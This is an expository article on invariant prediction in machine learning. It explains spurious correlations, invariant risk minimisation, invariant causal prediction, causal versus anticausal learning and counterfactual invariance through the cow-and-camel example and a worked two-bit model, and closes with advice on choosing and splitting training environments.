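# Invariance to Nuisance Variables and Sensitivity to Causal Signal in Learned Predictors

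## Predictors that ignore nuisance and respond to signal

A learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to examples so that it can estimate a target, such as the name of an animal, from an input, such as a photograph. Fitting favours any pattern that helps on the examples, including some that hold only because of how people gathered the data. In the standard example, a neural network has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can do well in training by separating green pictures from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Researchers who study invariant prediction try to prevent such failures by comparing data from several sources and keeping only the relations that stay the same in all of them.

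*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the cow and camel classifier as a thought experiment, without measurements. The beach in that example comes from a real failure reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which lists the labels a commercial image tagger gave to three photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its five strongest labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for another seaside picture its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

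Three pictures are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also built a larger test from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. They took 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, trained a standard image classifier on pictures from ten sites, and tested it on pictures from those sites and nine others. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of pictures from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so they think it probably does not explain the gap. When they cropped each picture down to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Scenery is evidently only part of the problem; differences in lighting and camera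 angle remain after cropping. *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a wildlife classifier meant to stay accurate when the region changes, still uses these pictures as a test, alongside others from the African savanna.

Adding a few images of cows on beaches to the training set may not help. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, hypothesises that a network quickly learns the simple rule that covers most examples (green means cow) and memorises the exceptions. It can then reach zero training error and still fail on new images of cows on beaches.

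### Environments, risk and interventions

An environment is a setting in which someone collects data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, suggest photographs from Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, and photographs from India, where many more stand in city streets. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

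R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for inputs X and targets Y from environment e.

The loss ℓ measures how badly the output f(X) misses the target Y. For the cow classifier, the risk in Ireland could be the fraction of Irish photographs it gets wrong. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the photographs from every available environment and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool.

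A predictor f can be split into a representation Φ and a final layer w, so that f(X) = w(Φ(X)). Φ transforms the raw input X, and w turns the result into an output. A useful representation for recognising cows would keep the animal's shape and drop the colour of the ground.

A structural equation model describes how data are generated by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. In a model of animal photographs, the background might depend on species, country and noise, and the animal's outline on species and noise. An intervention changes one or more of these equations, which creates a new environment. For example, moving a herd to a beach changes the equation for the background but not the equation for the outline.

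What one wants is low risk in environments that nobody has sampled yet. Arjovsky and colleagues express this as a worst-case risk,

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all environments e in E_all,

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and E_all contains every environment that permitted interventions can produce, including hypothetical ones. By this measure a cow classifier is only as good as its record in its worst landscape.

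Arjovsky and colleagues permit only interventions that preserve the way the target depends on its causes, although the amount of noise in the target may vary within a finite range. Without this restriction, past data would be no guide to the future. The restriction is an assumption about the world, and no amount of training data can guarantee that it will continue to hold.

### Two requirements

A nuisance variable is a feature that may correlate with the target but should not change the prediction, such as grass when the task is to recognize cows. An association between a nuisance variable and the target is a spurious correlation if it can weaken, vanish or reverse in a new environment. The causal signal consists of the features that the prediction should respond to and whose relation to the target is expected to persist across environments, such as the shape of a cow's body and head.

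We can write the input as a pair (s, n), where s is the signal and n is the nuisance. A good predictor must both ignore n and respond to s.

- Insensitivity to nuisance: f(s, n) = f(s, n′) for any two values n and n′. Move the cow from the pasture to the beach and the output stays put.
- Sensitivity to signal: f(s, n) ≠ f(s′, n) whenever s and s′ call for different predictions. Replace the cow with a camel on the same patch of grass and the output changes.

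Ignoring nuisance does not imply responding to signal, or the reverse, though the word "robustness" makes the two easy to confuse. A classifier that returns "cow" for every photograph is perfectly insensitive to nuisance, since changing the scenery never alters its output, but it is useless. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly observe that in regression, a prediction that uses no features is invariant but has little predictive power.

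Milder cases are harder to spot. Suppose a training method suppresses colour in general to suppress the colour of the ground. The resulting classifier would pass any check that swaps backgrounds, but it would no longer use the colour of the animal's coat, which is a fair clue to the species. Checks for reliance on nuisance therefore need to be paired with checks for lost signal.

### The two-bit model

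Both conditions can be computed in a small example from Kamath and colleagues, which consists of a label and two bits. It simplifies an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the image task, the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, and each digit is either red or green.

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit X₁ is a noisy copy of Y that differs from it with probability 0.25 in every environment. The colour bit X₂ is another noisy copy of Y, but its probability of differing, β, depends on the environment. β is 0.1 and 0.2 in two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Given Y, the errors in the two bits are independent. In the cow example, X₁ corresponds to the shape of an animal seen through haze and X₂ to the colour of the ground.

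(In the image task the label derives from the digit, with a quarter of the labels flipped, whereas Kamath and colleagues derive the digit bit from the label. With equally common classes the two recipes give the same joint distribution, so nothing below depends on which way that arrow points.)

If we pool equal amounts of data from the two training environments and apply ERM with square loss, the best output for a given input is the average of Y over all pooled examples with that input. In the pool, the colour disagrees with the label with probability (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15.

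Take the input where both bits are +1. If the label is +1, both copies are right, which has probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. If the label is −1, both copies are wrong, which has probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The two labels are equally common, so the average of Y is

f(+1, +1) = (0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) ≈ 0.889.

Next take a digit bit of +1 and a colour bit of −1. Under label +1 the digit is right and the colour wrong, with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. Under label −1 it is the other way round, with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. Hence

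f(+1, −1) = (0.1125 − 0.2125) / (0.1125 + 0.2125) ≈ −0.308.

By symmetry, the remaining outputs are 0.308 when the digit is −1 and the colour is +1, and −0.889 when both are −1. In all four cases the output has the same sign as the colour, and the digit changes only its magnitude. The predictor is therefore wrong exactly as often as the colour disagrees with the label, which is 10% and 20% of the time in the training environments and 90% of the time at test.

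The table compares the ERM solution with the best predictor that uses only the digit, which outputs 0.5 × X₁, and with the constant 0. The loss is half the squared error, as in Kamath and colleagues. They give the three test losses, and the other entries follow by the same arithmetic.

| Predictor | Change in output when the colour flips | Change in output when the digit flips | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
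|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 1.197 | 0.581 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Digit only | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ERM solution responds to the digit about half as strongly as it responds to the colour. The constant predictor ignores colour, as does the digit-only predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that if β can take any value between 0 and 1, these two are the only invariant predictors in the model, meaning the only ones whose final layer is optimal on their representation in every environment. Since both are invariant, any workable method must also require low loss to select the digit-only predictor, which has a loss of 0.375 compared with 0.5 for the constant.

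The ERM solution comfortably beats the digit-only predictor in both training environments. Its loss grows linearly with β, exceeding that of the digit-only predictor at a β of about 0.30 and that of the constant predictor at about 0.43. Someone confident that colour would never disagree with the label more than 30% of the time would do better to use the ERM solution. Discarding colour makes sense if larger shifts are expected or can't be ruled out.

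ERM relies on colour here because the digit is a noisy predictor of the label. If the digit bit always matched the label, the pooled solution would be X₁ alone. With any mismatch between the two, colour adds information about the label in the pooled data, and the predictor that minimises average loss uses it.

A real network behaves much as the algebra predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by ERM on the coloured digits, and it reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. A predictor that used only colour would get 85% and 10%. A network trained on greyscale versions of the same images reached 73.0% at test, close to the 75% that the label noise allows, so the digits were learnable without colour.

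### Why a varying correlation counts against a feature

Someone who keeps the two training sets separate can see which bit to distrust without knowing anything about digits or ink. Among examples with X₁ = +1, the average label is 0.5 in both environments. Among examples with X₂ = +1, it is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. If the relation between colour and label were fixed, these two averages would agree up to sampling error. Sampling error is not a serious obstacle, because the difference between 10% and 20% disagreement between colour and label is about two standard errors with 100 images per environment and more than six with 1,000.

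The same reasoning applies to the cows. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country in which 80% of cow photographs show green pasture and another in which 90% do. Both correlations are strong enough to help a classifier. But the difference between them shows that something besides the animal affects the background, and that factor may be quite different in a third country. The data don't show how much the correlation will change there, and a shift from 90% to 80% doesn't prove that it will reverse.

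If a feature's relationship to the label varies across training environments, that is evidence against relying on the feature, but a constant relationship doesn't show that the feature is reliable, because the environments may share the same accidental correlation. If the colour bit had disagreed with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, it would have looked stable, and comparing them would have given no warning that the relationship would change in the test environment.

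Shuffling the two training sets together destroys what evidence there is that colour's relation to the label varies. If the mixed data are split in half at random, colour disagrees with the label about 15% of the time in each half, and the digit about 25%. Both relations now look constant, and the only visible difference is that colour is the better predictor. Collecting more data in the same way would only make these estimates more precise.

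Shuffling is nonetheless routine, because most learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, and shuffling makes that roughly true. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST itself as an example. The original handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and its compilers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. A test score then gives a fair estimate of performance on that mix, but shuffling discards the information about what changed from one group of writers to the next.

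Keeping the environments separate and weighting them differently is not enough either. In any weighted average of the two training environments, predicting from colour gives an error between 10% and 20%, below the 25% from predicting by digit, so the predictor follows colour whatever the weights. The training criterion has to use the environment labels in some way other than averaging.

### From autonomy in econometrics to invariant training

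The economist Trygve Haavelmo raised this problem in 1944, when he asked why simple relations that fit one stretch of economic data so often break down in the next. Cartwright's *A Case Study in Realism* quotes his analogy. If you drive a car on a flat, dry road and record how far down the throttle is and how fast the car goes, you will find a relation between the two that is accurate enough to drive by. But it may fail as soon as some working part of the car changes, because it depends on many other relations continuing to hold. Haavelmo wrote that such a relation has very little "autonomy". His teacher Ragnar Frisch treated autonomy as a matter of degree, with a relation having more of it the better it survives changes elsewhere in the system. The relation between green grass and cows also has little autonomy, since grass predicts cows accurately only while the conditions that link them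 stay the same.

Cartwright reads Haavelmo and Frisch as holding that an autonomous relation is stable because it describes the inner mechanism. She contrasts them with a later school of econometricians around David Hendry, who still required relations to stay stable under policy changes but no longer required a theory of the mechanism.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015; journal version 2016) turned autonomy into a statistical test in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It was already well known that the distribution of a target given its direct causes stays the same when interventions act on other variables. Peters and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction. If we collect every model whose predictions are invariant across the available environments, the causal model will be among them with high probability. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests sets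 of measured variables for a stable relation to the target and keeps the variables common to every set that passes.

ICP needs variables that could plausibly be causes, such as the activity of a gene. Arjovsky and colleagues objected in 2019 that the pixels of a photograph are not such variables, since no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow, and that ICP's search grows exponentially with the number of variables. They proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation on which the same final layer is optimal in all training environments. IRM needs no causal graph of the observed variables. They consider this an advantage because some stable relationships, such as the ideal gas law, are hard to write as causes and effects yet hold from one experiment to the next.

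IRM attracted a large following and much criticism. Lopez-Paz, who co-authored it, still defends the principle of seeking what stays the same across environments, but he concedes that there was limited empirical evidence that IRM improved on ERM.

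## Deciding what counts as nuisance and what counts as signal

Comparing environments can reveal that a relation varies, but someone still has to decide whether a predictor should use it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review's text. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the prediction. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, genre helps predict the rating. Someone predicting this reviewer's rating of the film may want to use genre, while someone comparing films across genres may not. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst.

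Even after the analyst has decided what counts as nuisance and what counts as signal, "what stays the same" can mean several things. The right meaning depends on how the data arose and on which shifts the predictor must withstand.

### Three kinds of invariance

Each of the following conditions asks a different quantity to stay the same in every environment e.

- **Marginal invariance:** P_e(Φ(X)) is the same. This protects against changes in how inputs look, such as a new camera, provided the mix of cases stays put. Domain-adversarial training aims for it. A second network tries to guess the environment from Φ(X), and training adjusts Φ until the guesses fail.
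- **Class-conditional invariance:** P_e(Φ(X) | Y) is the same. This protects against a nuisance that changes within a class, as when cows move from grass to sand, and it can still hold when one class becomes more common. Conditional domain-adversarial training plays the guessing game separately within each class.
- **Predictive invariance:** P_e(Y | Φ(X)) is the same, or at least its mean is. This protects against changes in the mix of inputs, as when a clinic starts to see older patients, provided that a given Φ(X) still implies the same chances for the label. ICP and IRM belong here.

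*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) distinguishes invariance of the label's whole distribution given Φ(X) from invariance of its mean. The two can differ when the label is a number. If the label becomes noisier in one environment while its mean given Φ(X) stays the same, IRM can accept Φ, but ICP rejects it because it compares whole distributions of prediction errors. When the label has only two values, the mean determines the distribution, so the two versions are equivalent.

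Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, observe that the conditions behind different training methods often contradict one another. This is easy to derive for two classes when the base rate (the share of examples labelled +1) differs between environments.

A designer who expects base rates to change has to choose among marginal, class-conditional and predictive invariance. Marginal and predictive invariance cannot both hold, because averaging P(Y | Φ(X)) over the distribution of Φ(X) gives the base rate, which would then have to be constant. Marginal and class-conditional invariance can both hold only if Φ(X) has the same distribution in the two classes, which makes it useless for prediction. Class-conditional and predictive invariance can both hold only if Φ(X) identifies the class without error.

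### The two-bit model with a changed base rate

So far the two labels have been equally common in the two-bit model. Suppose that in a new environment 80% of labels are +1, while the digit bit still copies the label with an error probability of 0.25. Label and digit are then both +1 in 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 of examples, and a −1 label comes with a +1 digit in 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Hence

P(Y = +1 | X₁ = +1) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.923,

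up from 0.75 when the labels were balanced. The digit now violates predictive invariance, although nothing has happened to the process that links it to the label. It still satisfies class-conditional invariance, since 75% of +1 labels come with a +1 digit in both environments. A method that insists on predictive invariance would reject the digit here, just as it rejects colour.

When the digit is −1, the change raises the probability of a +1 label from 0.25 to 0.571, so +1 becomes the better guess whatever the digit. Always answering +1 is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for following the digit. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) warns more generally that a good invariant predictor may be far from optimal in a particular new environment.

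In the reversed recipe, the label copies the digit with an error probability of 0.25, as in the image task. If the share of +1 digits rises to 80% of the images, the same numbers appear in different places.

| Quantity | Balanced data, either recipe | Digit copies label; 80% of labels are +1 | Label copies digit; 80% of digits are +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X₁ = +1) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| P(X₁ = +1 given Y = +1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.923 |
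| P(X₁ = +1 given Y = −1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.571 |
| P(Y = +1 given X₁ = +1) | 0.75 | 0.923 | 0.75 |
| P(Y = +1 given X₁ = −1) | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the digit satisfies predictive invariance but violates class-conditional invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve their coloured-digit task as well as IRM, but point out that it would fail if the mix of digits changed. No amount of balanced data could show which of the two right-hand columns describes the next environment.

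### Where matching the inputs fails

Marginal invariance doesn't even rule out colour in the original two-bit model. With balanced labels, half of the colour bits are +1 whatever the value of β, so a representation of colour alone satisfies marginal invariance in all three environments. Colour also gives a lower training error than the digit. Class-conditional invariance rules colour out, because the share of +1 colour bits among +1 labels is 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other.

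Matching the inputs can also rule out a predictor that works in both environments. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on the number line. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either environment. If Φ adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the two environments have opposite labels at every point. A classifier on Φ that makes no errors in training therefore gets every test input wrong.

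Here half the labels are 1 in both environments, so the alignment alone causes the problem. Different base rates make it worse. If half the labels are positive in training and 90% are positive at test, a classifier that is perfect in training must label half the test cases positive once the distributions of Φ(X) match, so at least 40% of its test predictions are wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues use these base rates and put the accuracy at no more than 20%, but these rates allow up to 60%.) Zhao and colleagues prove a more general trade-off between matching and joint error when base rates differ, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" in that case.

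The natural setting for domain-invariant representations is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that assigns labels does not. Even there, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the training environment alone does better, because requiring the representation's distribution to match exactly across environments is too strict when the environments already overlap.

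### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain why the direction of causation matters for prediction. Prediction is causal when the input causes the label and anticausal when the label causes the input. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so either can change without the other.

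In one of their causal examples, a program predicts from a genome sequence how a cell will splice it. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the same, so P(Y | X) should carry over. Their anticausal example is the handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. People's handwriting need not change when 7s become more common, so P(X | Y) stays the same while P(Y | X) changes.

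Bayes' rule then corrects the predictor, but only if the shift is in the base rate. In the two-bit model, a +1 digit is three times as likely under a +1 label as under a −1 label. With 80% of labels +1, the odds of a +1 label are 4 to 1 before seeing the digit and 12 to 1 after seeing a +1 digit, a probability of 0.923. The new base rate p can be estimated from unlabelled new images. The share of +1 digits among them is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), so a share of 0.65 gives p = 0.8.

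Schölkopf and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from data on two variables which causes the other without further assumptions, such as that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise. For most tasks, the causal direction has to come from background knowledge.

Wang and Veitch extend the analysis to inputs that mix signal with nuisance. In their setting, hidden nuisance factors affect the input but not the label, a hidden common cause links those factors to the label, and only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. They prove that just three families of causal graph fit, and each has an example in which the signal part of the input satisfies a different condition:

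- A disease alters a photograph of the retina, as do the room's lighting and the state of the camera. The signal satisfies class-conditional invariance. (The example idealises a screening model deployed at 11 clinics in Thailand, whose performance varied from clinic to clinic.)
- A battery of medical tests reflects both causes and effects of a disease, and patient demographics confound them in ways that differ by hospital. The signal reduces to the direct causes and satisfies predictive invariance.
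- Readers judge whether a product review is helpful, and upbeat people both write upbeat reviews and approve of more of them. The signal satisfies marginal invariance.

So even marginal invariance is sometimes appropriate, but these results assume that the shift comes only from the hidden common cause. A new disease strain that damages the retina differently would violate that assumption in the first case.

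### Counterfactual invariance

An analyst who can name and measure a nuisance variable Z can define the goal without mentioning environments. Z might be the sentiment of a product review, or the length of an answer that a reward model scores. Write X(z) for the input that would have appeared had Z taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

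f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. A constant predictor passes, so they look for the lowest risk among the predictors that do.

We usually can't observe both X(z) and X(z′), although people can sometimes write or generate such pairs and train models on them. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that we can test with ordinary data. These conditions depend on the causal direction and on why Z and Y are associated. Confounding means that Z and Y share a cause. For example, book buyers may write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. Selection means that entry into the sample depends on both Z and Y, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films attract that many.

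| How the data arose | What counterfactual invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The input causes the label; confounding but no selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The input causes the label; selection but no confounding | f(X) is independent of Z given Y, if the association is purely spurious |

"Purely spurious" means that once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The film ratings belong in the top row because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Among five-star reviews, predictions should therefore have the same distribution for comedies as for horror films. Helpfulness votes come after the text, so under confounding alone the predictions should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall. Selection changes the condition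 because it makes the signal and the nuisance statistically dependent within the sample, and comparing only examples with the same label removes that dependence.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy them and still react to Z. To test them in practice, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one anticausal test, the label was the review score, and they planted a nuisance by altering the words "the" and "a". Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels at best under the matching penalty, which conditions on the label, and 2.8% at best under the mismatched one. In another anticausal test, on whether a product carried a "Clothing" tag, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives. Unlike most practitioners,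 the experimenters knew the causal structure and controlled the strength of the association.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training remains the best such predictor after certain shifts in the link between Z and Y. The theorem assumes that P(Y) stays fixed, so it does not cover the base-rate change above. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, apply the idea to clinical notes pooled from two sites, where a model can learn to recognise a site by its acronyms and guess the label from the site's usual rate. Their robustness result also assumes a fixed P(Y), but in one of their examples, mentions of substance abuse become rarer at one site while the other may stay stable. This lowers the overall rate unless a change in the mix of sites offsets the drop.

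Counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The extra detail depends on sentiment, so an invariant predictor cannot use it, even if it would improve predictions in every environment.

### The dispute over human annotations

Most image classifiers learn from labels that people provided, and researchers disagree about whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call digit recognition anticausal (the label causes the image), and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) holds that classifiers more often seem to infer causes from effects than the reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues give the opposite view to a fictional student, Eric, who argues that annotators look at the pixels and then write a label, so the image causes the label.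 If annotators nearly always agree, and label the same way everywhere, P(Y | X) is stable and ERM has a good chance of success. His friend Irma accepts this for annotations but raises the case of an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result, which does not come from anyone looking at the image.

Much of the disagreement is over what Y stands for. With an image of handwriting, for example, Y could be what the writer intended, which comes before the image, or an annotator's label, which comes after it. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing an image of a skin lesion could have changed a doctor's judgment on sight that it was "suspicious", so predicting that label is causal. It would not have changed a biopsy result, so predicting the result is anticausal.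 Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. For text, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) classes predicting a writer's intent as anticausal if the writer declared it before writing, and as causal if other people inferred it from the text.

The causal direction matters less when images are clear. If the digit bit were wrong only 1% of the time, raising the base rate from 50% to 80% would move P(Y = +1 | X₁ = +1) from 0.99 to 0.997. The direction matters more for ambiguous inputs, which are common in medicine. Eric's argument also concerns the whole image. If P(Y | X) is stable, some classifier works everywhere, but ERM may still learn one that relies on grass instead.

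Some tasks fit neither direction, because the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, or because the label's own mechanism changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, note that the general mixed problem remains open and propose a method for some cases. Suppose that at every hospital a blood marker averages 10 in sick patients of a given age and 4 in healthy ones, while the risk of disease at that age varies between hospitals. If the marker averages 7 among patients of that age at a new hospital, half of them are sick, since 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7. The method needs unlabelled data from the new environment and an effect of the label whose average, given the label and the other inputs used, is stable across environments. In simulations and a laboratory optical system, it beat the baselines that Goddard and Xiang tried.

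### A procedure for choosing

A classifier for skin cancer, trained on biopsy results from several clinics, shows how the pieces fit together.

1. **Draw the graph.** Ask how each label came about, who entered the sample and which equipment recorded the input. Here disease and camera both affect the image. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so the image also affects who enters the sample.
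2. **List the expected shifts.** The classifier might move to a clinic with a new camera or more cancer. It might instead move from biopsied lesions to all lesions.
3. **Choose the condition.** For a new clinic with the same referral habits, class-conditional invariance fits, together with a correction for the base rate. It fails for the move to all lesions, because benign lesions that worried a doctor look different from ordinary moles. Predictive invariance fits that move better, provided that doctors chose on appearance alone and Φ keeps what they looked at. The graph is the same in both cases, and only the expected shift differs.
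4. **Write down, before training, what would show the choice to be wrong.** For class-conditional invariance, that would be a labelled sample from another clinic in which confirmed cancers have a different distribution of Φ(X). For predictive invariance, it would be a different cancer rate among lesions with the same Φ(X). Such checks need not be large: in the two-bit model, 100 labelled examples with a +1 digit would put a true rate of 0.923 about four standard errors away from the expected 0.75.

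## Choosing the training environments

An invariance condition rules out only predictors that violate it across the environments tested. For predictive invariance, the condition behind ICP and IRM, useful environments differ in the nuisance, share the same mechanism for the target, and overlap in their signal values. The two-bit model shows what goes wrong otherwise.

If a nuisance variable has the same relation to the label in every training environment, comparing environments cannot distinguish it from signal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyzes a Gaussian case in which environments differ only in how far the label shifts the nuisance. When that shift is the same everywhere, the paper's criterion cannot separate signal from nuisance. Two environments may also be too few. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) constructs a case in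 which one feature alone and a pair of features both have a stable relation to the target across two environments, and only a third environment rules out the pair. The number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways the nuisance can vary.

The target's mechanism has to stay fixed, since the relation between the target and its direct causes can otherwise change. For example, if careless annotators at a second site flip 35% of labels rather than 25%, the mean label at digit +1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the digit looks unstable. As long as the target's mechanism is fixed, interventions may even change the relations among the other variables, as *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves.

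Overlap between environments matters because, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, IRM compares mean labels only at values of Φ(X) that occur in more than one environment. Suppose one environment contains only images with digit +1 and the other only images with digit −1. A representation that keeps both digit and colour shares no values across the two environments, so IRM has nothing to compare. The predictor with the lowest loss then counts as invariant, even though it follows colour.

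### Where environments come from

Peters and colleagues accept ordinary observations, known interventions on known variables, interventions at unknown places, and observations from changed surroundings. Researchers don't need to know which variables an intervention changed directly, as long as the target was not one of them. In the gene-knockout data they use, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in knockout samples than in ordinary ones, although the experimenters had not knocked out that gene. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares such data to a natural experiment, with the ordinary samples as the control group and each changed environment as a treatment group.

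Outside the laboratory, environments usually come from records kept for another purpose. Hospital and device identifiers may be plentiful, but Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that it remains unclear how best to turn them into environments. Each common source can vary some nuisance variable, but it can also change the mechanism that produces the target.

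| Source | What it can vary | How it can disturb the target's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Equipment, scenery, local habits | Unmeasured causes of the target differ between sites |
| Times | Software versions, fashions, wear on sensors | The meaning of the target drifts |
| Annotators | The mix of examples each person saw | People apply different standards to the same example |
| Experiments | Whatever the experimenter changes | A side effect reaches the target |

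Splitting by annotator is the riskiest of these options when the target is the annotator's own label, because the annotator is then part of the mechanism that must stay fixed. Splitting by time is popular because dates are easy to obtain. *TIF* (2025), which trains detectors of malicious Android apps to find features that stay predictive over the years, stresses that a split helps only if it exposes the unstable features.

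### Splitting a single dataset

Often the analyst has only one dataset and must split it into environments. A random split would give the environments roughly the same distribution, so the split has to be based on a recorded variable U. Peters and colleagues allow any U that the target does not influence, directly or through other variables. A variable whose value was fixed before the target's meets this condition, such as the month of a patient's admission when the target is a later complication.

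The rule follows from a property of structural equation models. Once we know all the direct causes of a variable, anything it does not influence tells us nothing more about it. If X_S stands for the direct causes of Y, then

P(Y | X_S, U = u) = P(Y | X_S) for every value u.

Splitting the data by U, or by any function of U, therefore leaves the relation between Y and its direct causes unchanged, so ICP keeps its guarantee against naming false causes. Peters and colleagues leave open how much such a split helps to identify the true ones.

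Colour in the two-bit model is a noisy copy of the label, so the rule forbids splitting the data by colour. If an analyst does so anyway, the mean label among images with digit +1 is 0.889 in the part with colour +1 and −0.308 in the part with colour −1. (These are also two of the outputs of pooled ERM, which averages the label over the same images.) The true signal appears to reverse between the two parts, although the process that links digit and label has not changed.

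Each part contains only one colour, so comparing the parts cannot show whether the relation between colour and label varies. The same is true for a representation that uses both digit and colour. An ideal invariance method applied to this split would reject the representation that uses only the digit and return the ERM solution, which has a test loss of 0.985.

If the records show which batch of ink each image used, and the batch affects only how often colour matches the label, the analyst can split the data by batch instead. The mean label when the digit is +1 is then 0.5 in both parts, but the mean label when the colour is +1 differs between them.

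Even under this rule, a variable that directly causes the target is safe to split by only if it is also among the predictors. For example, an image's label doesn't affect who the annotator is, but strict and lenient annotators label the same image differently. Hidden causes create a similar problem. If smoking raises the risk of a disease, nobody recorded who smokes, and patients at one hospital smoke more, the disease rate given the recorded causes will differ between hospitals.

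A permitted split can also be useless. In the image task, where the label derives from the digit, the rule allows a split by digit, but each part then contains only one digit value, so the parts do not overlap in digit value.

The guarantee also covers only direct causes. If the label produces the digit bit and the sites have different base rates, splitting by site makes the digit look unstable.

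### Pooling environments

Analysts may want to merge small environments. Peters and colleagues show that merging preserves ICP's guarantee, because if the target's distribution given its direct causes is the same in each environment, it is the same in any mixture of them. But merging can average away the differences between environments that reveal a nuisance variable.

Suppose four sites supply 50 images each, and colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time at two of them and 20% at the other two. The expected difference between a 10% site and a 20% site is about 1.4 standard errors, which is easy to miss. Merging the sites that have the same rate gives two environments of 100 images and raises the expected difference to 2 standard errors. Merging each 10% site with a 20% site removes the difference, as shuffling does.

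Peters and colleagues describe the choice of whether to pool environments as a trade-off between statistical power and identifiability. If every distribution were known exactly, keeping environments separate could add to the causes ICP identifies but never remove any. With finite samples, they suggest either choosing the grouping in advance, typically without pooling if each environment is large enough, or trying several groupings and using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number tried.

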